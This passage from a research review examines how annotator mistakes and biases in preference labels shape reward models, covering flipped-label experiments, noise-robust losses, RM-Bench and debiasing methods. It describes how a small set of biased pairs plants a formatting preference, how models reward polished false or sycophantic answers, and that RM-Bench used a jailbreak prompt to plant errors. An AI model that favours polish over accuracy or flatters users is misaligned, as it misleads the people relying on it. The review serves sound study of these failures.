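A swapped answer should lose marks for relevance, but its facts are as likely to be right as those in the model's other answers. Annotators had instructions to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, yet they flagged swapped answers more often for factual errors and self-contradiction. They did not do so for repetition or refusal, which are easier to see.

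The researchers suspect a halo effect, in which annotators quickly decided the answer was bad and then expected it to have other faults. Alternatively, some annotators may have misunderstood the question and marked an answer as factually wrong because it didn't fit the request. Either way, the accuracy flags partly measured relevance. The test covers only bad first impressions, so it doesn't directly show that good ones lead annotators to miss errors. Correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 also track helpfulness closely, but that may partly be because good answers tend to be accurate.

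Asking annotators about specific errors can also affect their overall scores. Crowdworkers who checked for errors gave overall scores that followed the error flags more closely than the scores from people who hadn't checked. Checking first may make annotators give errors more weight, or they may just want their answers to be consistent.

Asking about accuracy separately doesn't help much if annotators haven't noticed the error. Wu and Aji repeated their comparisons with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. Crowdworkers rated short correct answers 963 for accuracy and short answers with several major errors 955, about what guessing would produce. The experts rated them 1040 and 787.

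### The cost of checking

Annotators can tell whether an answer reads well by reading it, but checking its facts takes research. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators judged each claim and recorded their evidence, which cost about $7.50 per claim. The longer Great Fire answer makes about seven checkable claims, so checking them all at that rate would cost about $50. A famous date should be cheaper to check than most claims, but the total could still far exceed the cost of a typical preference label.

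Hosking and colleagues asked annotators to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them only £0.60 to check each pair of answers for every type of error. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so the typical annotator spent less than three minutes on each pair. Anyone who carefully researched every claim would have earned much less per hour.

Many annotators don't read both answers to the end. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how people read by blurring the text of 1,000 pairs from the Helpful and Harmless dataset. The 300 crowdworkers had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them, and three people judged each pair.

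Annotators skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially in the one they rejected. On average, they skipped 22 words in the rejected answer and 16 in the chosen one. Some of these were words such as "a" and "the", which readers often skip anyway, but the pattern suggests that annotators often decided before they finished reading, in which case they would miss an error in the last sentence.

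Annotators reread something in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38% and the rejected answer in 25%. Among those who reread anything, 74% finished with the answer they chose, perhaps as a final check. Annotators may notice a contradiction or a clumsy sentence when they reread, but they won't notice a wrong date if they don't know the right one.

Annotators who agreed were more likely to have reread something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers. But both groups had read about the same proportion of the text, so high agreement doesn't mean that people read everything. The study supports the effort explanation only indirectly, because the blurred text made reading slower and less natural, and the study didn't measure whether annotators noticed factual errors.

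If the effort of checking is the problem, annotators should penalise false statements more when checking is easy. That seems to happen with summaries, where they can compare each claim with the original text. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song et al., 2023) analysed a sample of OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, using GPT-4 to split each summary into single facts and check them against the original. Invented facts, excessive brevity and irrelevant material were among the features that people liked least. Summaries differ from chatbot answers in other ways too, so easier checking may not be the only reason.

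### Specialists, practice and fact-checking tools

Even specialists can be poor at spotting errors in their own fields. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD students to check claims in AI-written research reports on questions the students had proposed. Each student had published in the field, and their full pay depended on passing a hidden test. The test was a set of 143 claims mixed in with the others, and the researchers had altered 120 of the 143 to make them false.

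The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. Even if the specialists wrongly rejected all 23 true claims, they must have accepted more than a quarter of the false ones. Some claims in such reports take hours to check, and in a pilot study annotators' attention faded over long sessions.

The specialists then reviewed verdicts and evidence from a series of increasingly capable AI fact-checkers. The specialists' accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first round and 90.9% after the third. Looking at the claims again probably doesn't explain the improvement by itself, because in the first round specialists corrected 80% of their mistakes when the AI was right and none when it was also wrong. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 17% of the time.

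Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran similar tests for Google DeepMind with online workers who had no special training in fact-checking. The workers, who could search the web, judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time. If mistakes were independent and all the sentences were equally hard, a majority vote of five people would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority votes, with an average of 5.5 people voting, were right only 80.6% of the time, so many of the mistakes were shared.

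In a later round, individual workers from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time without help. The researchers attribute the improvement to practice, but the workers also seem to have taken longer. They judged about 25 sentences an hour in the first round and 13 in the later one, although the second figure includes people who had AI help. Randomly assigning different time limits could separate the effect of practice from the effect of extra time.

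Jain and colleagues also tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output to show people, focusing on the 280 sentences where the AI was least certain. Showing search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's verdict was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, people were less accurate than they were without help. However, *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes findings on explanations and reliance on AI as conflicting.

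The AI misled Huang's specialists less often, even though they saw its verdicts and reasoning. They knew the subjects better and had recorded their own verdicts first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research showing that making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's can reduce over-reliance. Neither team varied the tone of the claims, so it isn't clear whether evidence reduces the advantage of a confident answer or just helps people catch errors in general.

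Accuracy in Jain's experiments was highest, at 91.3%, when the team kept the AI's confident verdicts and used the majority vote of people who had seen the quotations for the other 280 sentences. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Once workers had more practice, however, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy on those sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

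## Reward models trained on altered labels

Researchers can study how annotators' mistakes affect a reward model by changing some labels in an existing preference dataset and training on the result. Much as theory predicts, random swaps shrink the gaps between scores, but one reward model lost less than five points of accuracy with 30% of labels swapped. Mistakes that all favour the same feature do far more damage. In one experiment, adding biased pairs that made up less than 1% of the data gave a reward model a strong preference for bold text. Some training methods tolerate random swaps well, but they can't detect an error that most annotators share.

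### Random swaps

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Wu trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, swapping 20% lowered it by 2.5, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

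The scores changed much more than the accuracy did. The average gap between chosen and rejected answers halved at a swap rate of about 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. These estimates are approximate because they come from a curve fitted to only five swap rates. By the flip formula, the gap should halve at 25% when annotators are almost evenly split and at lower rates when preferences are clearer, such as 19% when nine in ten annotators agree. The smaller model fits that range, while the larger one kept more of its gap than an ideal Bradley–Terry fit would. As the swap rate rose, confident correct predictions became rarer, but confident wrong ones did not become more common. This supports the prediction that random error weakens preferences without reversing them.

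The accuracy losses look small partly because the test labels contain mistakes too. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the dataset's labels were already wrong. If Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers made independent mistakes equally often, their 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%. At that rate, each measured loss would be half the true loss.

The reward models also relied more on length as more labels were swapped. The correlation between answer length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at 30% swaps. At 50%, the scores were nearly equal but still tended to rise with length. Labels swapped at that rate contain no information about length, so this tendency presumably came from the network or the training process. Random error can therefore introduce a slight bias when there isn't enough good evidence to outweigh it.

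The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps, most of the signal survived, but swapping the 30% with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed it. Wu argues that the model learns mostly from close pairs. This fits the Bradley–Terry loss, whose gradient is larger for pairs that the model hasn't yet separated. But the experiment reversed all of these close pairs, whereas annotators who were merely unsure would label at least half of them correctly.

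*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of swapping them. A random label matches the original half the time, so replacing 50% of the labels is roughly like swapping 25%. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% with the original labels to 80.4% with a quarter replaced, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three quarters. With three quarters replaced, accuracy was 87% on ordinary chat pairs but only 55% on the harder ones, so random error seems to affect subtle distinctions first.

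Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the altered reward models to pick the best answer to each prompt. A reward model trained on the original labels then graded the picks. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%. But the altered models' own scores kept rising with the number of answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

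Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) measured the effect on trained policies in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by GPT-4. A separate reward model compared the model's answers with those of a policy trained on unaltered labels. The policy trained on flipped labels had a win rate of 45.9% when 10% of labels were flipped and 34.5% when 30% were, where 50% would mean the two policies were equally good. Part of this loss may come from weaker training, because with a fixed drift penalty, smaller score gaps move the policy less far from where it started.

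### Selecting pairs by agreement

In OpenAI's summarisation dataset, some pairs have labels from more than 20 people, with votes ranging from 22–0 to 11–11. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) drew four training sets of 2,000 pairs from this dataset: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a deliberate mixture of agreement levels, and one sampled at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested each model on 1,267 other pairs.

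The low-agreement model learned slowly and was clearly the least accurate. When annotators split 11–11, the recorded choice is little better than random, so this training set resembled one with very heavy random labelling error. The mixed-agreement model was the most accurate, followed by the high-agreement model. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, and that a model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial differences.

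They also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Factual consistency means the summary's claims match the article.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
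| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The scores of the model that best predicted people's choices correlated less than half as strongly with factual consistency as those of the high-agreement model. A developer who looked only at test accuracy would still have chosen the first model. However, the random sample had nearly the same spread of agreement as the mixed set, and the model trained on it had twice the correlation with factual consistency. Because such similar training sets produced such different results, the apparent trade-off between accuracy and factual consistency may be due to chance.

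Gooding and Mansoor then used each reward model to train a small summariser and measured how much the summariser's wording overlapped with reference summaries. Overlap was highest with the mixed-agreement reward model and lowest with the low-agreement one. This is some evidence against training only on pairs where everyone agrees, but word overlap is a poor measure of factual accuracy, since a summary with one wrong number can match the reference almost perfectly.

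### A small, consistent bias

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested how little biased data it takes to change a reward model. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed those that contained the formatting being studied, either bold text or lists. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in this formatting, and always marked the formatted answer as chosen. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted answer in 200 new pairs of the same kind. An unbiased model would do so about half the time.

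| Biased pairs, as a share of the data | Preferred bold text | Preferred lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

In a dataset of this size, 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. For lists, 0.14%, or at most about 100 pairs, was enough to produce most of the effect.

Random labelling mistakes mostly cancel out, so a much smaller number of mistakes that all favour the same feature can outweigh them. Suppose labels are swapped at random in 20% of 71,600 pairs, or 14,320, and each of those pairs has one formatted answer and one plain one. If each answer was equally likely to win before the swap, about half the swaps would favour formatting and half would count against it, with a typical imbalance of √14,320, or about 120 pairs. Five hundred mislabelled pairs that all favour formatting would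 be about four times that imbalance, even though there are nearly 30 times as many random mistakes.

The added pairs also had an unusually strong effect. Their answers differed only in formatting, so the reward model could fit them only by giving formatting a higher score, and the researchers had removed the pairs in which a formatted answer lost. An ordinary dataset would include those losing pairs as contrary evidence, so the same number of biased labels would probably have less effect. But ordinary data can produce an equally strong bias without tampering. When the researchers trained a reward model without removing or adding formatted pairs, it preferred bold text in 89% of tests and lists in 92.5%.

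Policies trained using the reward models picked up their bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had a language model write five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the language model on those pairs with DPO. Reward models with a stronger bias towards bold text produced policies that used more of it. Even the reward model trained without the added pairs made the policy use more formatting than before. The effect was stronger when the policy kept writing new answers for the reward model to score during training. After one round on 20,000 prompts, such a policy was about as biased as one trained on 60,000 prompts in a single batch. They point out that a policy can change its formatting much more easily than improve its content.

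Deleting every answer with bold text or lists removed 57% of the pairs. A reward model trained on the rest had almost no formatting bias, but its accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat pairs fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. A reward model that gives each answer separate scores for quality and formatting worked better. The two scores together have to predict the label, while a penalty keeps the quality score from varying with the amount of formatting. This reduced the preference for bold text to 50.5% and for lists to 53%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method requires counting bold words and list items automatically, and there is no equally simple way to count factual errors.

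### Random and patterned errors at the same rate

Luo and colleagues compared random and patterned flips in simulations where they knew the true reward. Each answer had several numerical features, and its reward was a weighted sum of them. The weights define a direction, and the learned reward puts more pairs in the wrong order as the angle between its direction and the true one grows.

With correct labels, the learned direction was off by about 9 degrees. The team then flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels. With ordinary training, the learned direction was off by an average of 22 degrees when the flips were random, and 34 degrees when they depended on a feature unrelated to the true reward.

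Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for a known flip rate reduced the overall error in the weights by about a third in the random case but left both angles unchanged. It restored the size of the scores without changing which answers ranked higher. Luo's own method reduced the larger angle only from 34 to 32 degrees.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, found a similar problem in language models. They flipped labels in the Helpful and Harmless dataset either at random or according to length, so that shorter answers won too often. Dr. DPO, which is designed to tolerate noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO when the flips depended on length and affected at least 20% of pairs. Their own method, which held up better, slightly alters the model's weights to see which pairs' score gaps shrink most, and gives those pairs less influence in training.

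### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Reward models are ordinarily trained as if every label were certain. Soft labels replace that certainty with a less extreme target probability. If three of five annotators choose B, the target for B can be 0.6 instead of 1. When each pair has only one label, a developer can assume an error rate, such as 20%, and set the target to 0.8. This is called label smoothing. It discourages extreme scores, but it also further shrinks score gaps that random flips have already reduced. In the earlier example, where random flips cut A's win rate from 90% to 74%, smoothing would lower the target to 64%.

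Other losses try to undo the flips. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, start with p, the model's probability that people truly prefer the answer marked as chosen. They put p and the flip rate, ε, into the flip formula, which gives the probability of the recorded label. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

The ordinary loss widens the gap between the two scores with a force of 1 − p. The new loss multiplies that force by

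(1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε)

If ε is 0.2 and the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.9, the label's influence is multiplied by 0.73. If the model gives that choice a probability of only 0.1, the multiplier is 0.23, because training treats a label that contradicts what the model has learned from other pairs as a probable mistake. At ε = 0.5 the label has no influence, and above 0.5 it pushes the model toward the response that was not chosen.

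Xu and colleagues estimate a separate ε for each pair from the lengths of the answers, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and the model's current scores. Luo and colleagues instead give each label a reliability weight. The weight stays at 1 unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts the label, and can fall to 0, which reverses the label. The table shows how often policies trained with several methods beat the policy trained with ordinary DPO on unaltered labels. PLC-DPO, another recent method, mixes the losses for the recorded label, its reverse and a tie.

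| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues' correction | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The last two methods work well when labels are flipped at random, but probably not because they find the flipped labels. PLC-DPO's corrections hit flipped pairs no more often than random corrections would have. Luo's method did better, but it caught only about 30% of the flips, and at least half the labels it flagged were correct. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels. They may have corrected mistakes in the original dataset, or kept the policy from fitting any single label too closely.

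Results on other benchmarks are less encouraging. Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random and measured win rates on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers. SimPO, a standard method that makes no allowance for wrong labels, fell from 32.1% to 25.1%. Their own method stayed ahead but lost slightly more, falling from 35.7% to 27.8%.

A single label also gives little information about whether it has been flipped. Luo and colleagues consider a label that is equally likely to be flipped or not. They calculate that for answers one point apart, even the best possible test that knew the true scores would misjudge whether the label was flipped 27% of the time.

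### Why these losses miss shared errors

Xu's loss can detect a mistake only if the label conflicts with what the model has learned from other labels. When annotators keep making the same mistake, there may be no such conflict. In the earlier model of missed errors, for example, 59.2% of annotators choose the polished false answer, B, and an ordinary reward model scores it 0.37 points above the true answer, A.

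Now suppose the developer uses Xu's loss with ε = 0.2. Training looks for the p that would produce the observed rate after flipping:

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.592, so p = 0.653

With the correction, the reward model estimates that 65.3% of people truly prefer B, and B's lead grows from 0.37 to 0.63 points, which makes the mistake worse. Random flips pull every preference towards 50%, so the loss pushes preferences away from 50% to compensate, even when the majority is wrong.

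With ε = 0.8, the equation gives p = 0.347, which correctly puts A ahead. But two explanations fit the labels equally well. Either most people prefer B and a few labels are wrong, or most people prefer A and most labels are wrong. More labels of the same kind can't settle which is true, so a developer would need outside information, such as a set of fact-checked pairs. Luo and colleagues note the same symmetry in their own loss, which is unchanged if every label and every reliability weight is reversed. Their method starts from an ordinary DPO model, so it initially takes the labels as correct.

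Estimating ε separately for each pair doesn't remove the ambiguity. Xu's features include how much the two answers differ in length, but not which is longer. The method could learn that labels are unreliable when the lengths differ a lot, but not that the mistakes usually favour the longer answer. If it raised ε above 0.5 for all of these pairs, it would also reverse the correct labels among them.

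Sun and colleagues prove that a model which closely matches noisy labels will usually recover the true order of the answers. But their proof assumes that annotators pick the better answer at least half the time, however close the two are in value, and this assumption can fail when an answer is fluent but false.

### Margins based on disagreement

*Beyond the Binary* changes how far apart the scores should be. For each training pair, the researchers asked Llama-3 70B, an open language model, to choose between the answers ten times, as a cheap substitute for ten annotators. They turned the votes into a margin, m, which is 1 if the votes are unanimous, 0 if they split five to five, and 0.6 if they split eight to two. The loss becomes

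loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the ordinary loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.69, the same as for a tie in ordinary training, so training keeps widening the gap. Contested pairs have a small margin, which adds less pressure to widen the gap.

The researchers tested the method on 150 pairs. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and the researchers compared the average estimate with the reward model's predictions. For the 106 prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The largest rise, from 0.25 to 0.38, was for the 34 of these prompts that came from datasets the model hadn't trained on. For the 44 prompts with a single correct answer, the correlation stayed at 0.80. The samples are small, and the researchers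 say there is mixed evidence on whether language models can imitate the variety of human preferences.

The margin measures how strongly the ten votes agree but not which answer they favour. Suppose the human label for the Great Fire pair is B, but Llama-3 picks A, which has the correct date, all ten times. The votes are unanimous, so m is 1, and training pushes B's score even further above A's. The votes are good evidence that the label is wrong, but the formula doesn't use that evidence. A developer could use the votes to flag labels for checking, although this would still miss errors that the language model shares with the annotators.

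## Tests that set accurate answers against polished errors

In 2024, a leading reward model was tested on pairs where the wrong answer was longer or better formatted than the correct one. It picked the correct answer 46.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. By July 2025 the best published figure was 93.5%, mainly because of better training data. Other biases remain, and most corrections applied to existing reward models improve accuracy on some pairs at the expense of others. Training data seems to have more influence than the base model on how strongly a reward model favours style, although none of the studies below cleanly separates the two.

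### How RM-Bench works

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models put accuracy before style. Earlier tests often paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well just by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* takes most of its correct and incorrect answers from the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

For general-knowledge questions, the team had GPT-4o write answers, then used a jailbreak prompt to make it insert factual errors into them. Human annotators checked that the first version was right and the second wrong, and the team dropped any question that failed either check. For mathematics and code, the team sampled many answers to each problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. A fourth part covers safety, where the right response is sometimes to refuse and sometimes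 to help.

GPT-4o's normal answers are detailed and use Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. The team had GPT-4o strip out the Markdown to make a plain version, and then summarise that to make a concise one. In the general-knowledge part, the correct answers average 423, 351 and 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the three styles. Each question therefore has three correct answers and three wrong ones, which make nine comparisons:

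| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct answer detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct answer detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that rated answers only on style would have 100% accuracy on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones. A model unaffected by style would have about the same accuracy on all three levels. The Great Fire pair would be a hard comparison because the false answer is longer.

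Liu, Yao and colleagues illustrate the problem with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, scored by the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The correct answer, which says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

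By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward lead of 0.18 for the longer wrong answer means that about 54% of annotators would prefer it to the correct one. If a policy were equally likely to give either answer before training, training it with β = 0.1 would make it about six times as likely to give the wrong answer as the correct one.

### From 46.6% to 93.5%

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The best overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard comparisons, it scored only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

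A high score on hard comparisons can also reflect the opposite bias, towards plainer answers. Another model in the same test, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, had this bias. It scored 69.4% on hard comparisons but only 57.5% on easy ones, and would often have rejected a correct answer for being detailed.

Two projects in 2025 raised scores by changing the training data. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on different parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, their human-labelled dataset. A model trained on the English parts scored 71.1% on hard comparisons, and one trained only on the multilingual part scored 80.0%.

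In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets. People labelled a small share of them and had to use a search engine whenever a label depended on facts. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar human-labelled examples. The team repeatedly trained a reward model, found the human-labelled pairs it got wrong, and collected more pairs like those. They trained the final models on 26 million pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

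| Reward model | Year | Overall | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 70.1% | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| HelpSteer3, English | 2025 | 79.9% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 71.1% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 2025 | 82.4% | 86.5% | 85.4% | 80.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 82.6% | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 92.8% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
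| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 2025 | 96.0% | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The HelpSteer3 hard scores may be a few points too high compared with the others. Wang and colleagues' three difficulty scores seem to weight every question equally, while the original test averages the scores from its four subject areas. The English model's three difficulty scores average 83.0%, but its overall score is 79.9%.

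The last model in the table also trained on pairs that the curation process had rejected, with their labels reversed. This raised its hard score from 86.5% to 93.5%. Many of the original labels may have wrongly favoured the more polished answer, though the extra data could also have helped in other ways.

In an early version of the project, training on 12 million additional uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. In a smaller experiment, filtering by language models alone raised the average score across several benchmarks by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3.

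Newer systems haven't clearly beaten these results. *Skill-RM* (2026), which uses a language model as a judge, scored 91.5% overall, below the 92.8% it lists for the standard Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

### Planted errors and natural ones

A reward model that scores 93.5% on RM-Bench won't necessarily catch 93.5% of polished errors in practice. The general-knowledge part of the test includes only planted errors that checkers confirmed, so it omits any they missed. Those are the errors most likely to have slipped past annotators in the training data too. This part also has at most 183 questions.

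The errors in mathematics and code are natural rather than planted, as are those in JudgeBench, which takes pairs of answers from difficult existing tests. The Skywork model that scored 93.5% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons scored 79.9% on JudgeBench's knowledge questions. JudgeBench's questions are harder, so the drop doesn't prove that planted errors are easier to detect, but it is a reason not to treat 93.5% as a general detection rate.

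Contamination could also inflate scores. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) lists it as a concern for many reward model benchmarks, including RM-Bench. RM-Bench's prompts came from public tests, and a training pool of 40 million pairs could contain some of them.

The concise answers also differ in content, not just style. A 40-token summary leaves out most of what a 400-token answer contains, so a reader might reasonably prefer the long answer despite one small error. RM-Bench counts that choice as wrong. This is fair if the developer puts accuracy first, but a reward model can then lose points for correctly predicting the overall preferences it was trained on.

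A higher hard score also does not guarantee a better policy. Liu, Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the performance of trained policies on mathematics, code and safety tests, but they compared only four reward models and the correlation was not quite statistically significant. Wang and colleagues trained policies with three reward models. The multilingual one had the highest hard score but produced the weakest policy on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, scoring 69.8% compared with 87.0% for the policy trained with the English reward model. However, AI judges grade Arena Hard, and they may also favour polished answers.

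WritingPreferenceBench tests the converse case by comparing pieces of writing that match in accuracy and length. On these pairs, reward models that output a single score perform close to chance. Their preference for style therefore seems to be mostly a preference for simple features such as length, rather than an ability to recognise good writing. Differences in taste may also explain part of the result.

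### Biases that remain

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They used questions with known answers, so they could change how an answer was presented while keeping its correctness fixed.

To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues collected correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems and had a language model lengthen the correct ones from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, was near chance on solutions of normal length but usually chose the correct one when it was long. Several newer models were instead more likely to reject a correct solution when it was long. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the preference for length had gone too far.

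All five models also preferred confident answers. When two answers were equally wrong, the models favoured the direct one over the one that began "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that hedge to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Crowdworkers tend to trust an assertive tone too, but the experiment doesn't show that the reward models learned this preference from them.

Fein and colleagues took only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. They were also sensitive to the order of options in multiple-choice questions, and their scores correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models.

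### Corrections and what they cost

Fein and colleagues corrected some of these biases without retraining. To find the direction that represents length, they averaged a reward model's internal activations on long answers and subtracted the average on short ones. If p is that direction, scaled to length one, and h is the activation for a new answer, the corrected activation is

h − (p · h)p

The reward model then computes its score from what remains. This reduced the biases towards length, confidence and position. With all three corrections, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

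The same method didn't work for sycophancy, because making a model agree less with mistaken users also made it agree less with users who were right. Corrections for stated confidence had to suit the model. At full strength, one correction raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

Simple length corrections can look more successful than they are. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tests an existing method that estimates how much of each score comes from length and subtracts it. On the reward model FsfairX, the method replaced a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones. Hard accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1%, but easy accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6%, and overall accuracy did not improve.

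Their own method looks for individual neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the question. When the reward model scores an answer, the method replaces each of these neurons' activations with that neuron's median value, so that style affects the score less. This barely hurt performance on easy comparisons but also did little for hard ones, where one reward model gained two points and another lost one.

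*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only a reward model's final layer, which turns activations into a score. It learns a separate correction for each of several features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each new set of answers, it applies the corrections for the features that most influence the scores, which it identifies without preference labels. Average hard accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% for the better of two retraining methods. Policies trained with one of the edited reward models were less wordy and sycophantic. The main results cover only tests designed to expose biases, so they don't measure how much accuracy the method loses when the polished answer is correct.

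Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, changed the weight of each training pair instead. They sampled many slightly altered versions of a trained reward model and recorded how the loss on each pair varied with the loss on RM-Bench. The susceptibility of a benchmark loss φ to a training pair is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where ℓ is the loss on that pair and L is the average training loss. If χ is negative, giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers solved for weights that would lower the loss on hard comparisons and raise it on easy ones, then retrained a 9-billion-parameter model. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the labels.

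| Correction | Source | Reward model | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty for length | Shinoda and colleagues | FsfairX | 88.4% → 82.4% | 49.8% → 59.6% | 71.3% → 73.0% |
| Estimated length effect removed | Shinoda and colleagues | FsfairX | 88.4% → 59.6% | 49.8% → 80.1% | 71.3% → 71.3% |
| Neurons set to median | Shinoda and colleagues | FsfairX | 88.4% → 89.0% | 49.8% → 49.0% | 71.3% → 71.2% |
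| Neurons set to median | Shinoda and colleagues | GRM | 86.7% → 86.2% | 45.7% → 47.6% | 68.0% → 68.6% |
| Pairs reweighted, 3 targets | Wang, Donoway and Murfet | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% → 73.6% | 42.4% → 56.6% | 66.9% → 66.4% |
| Pairs reweighted, 15 targets | Wang, Donoway and Murfet | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% → 82.0% | 42.4% → 52.6% | 66.9% → 68.6% |

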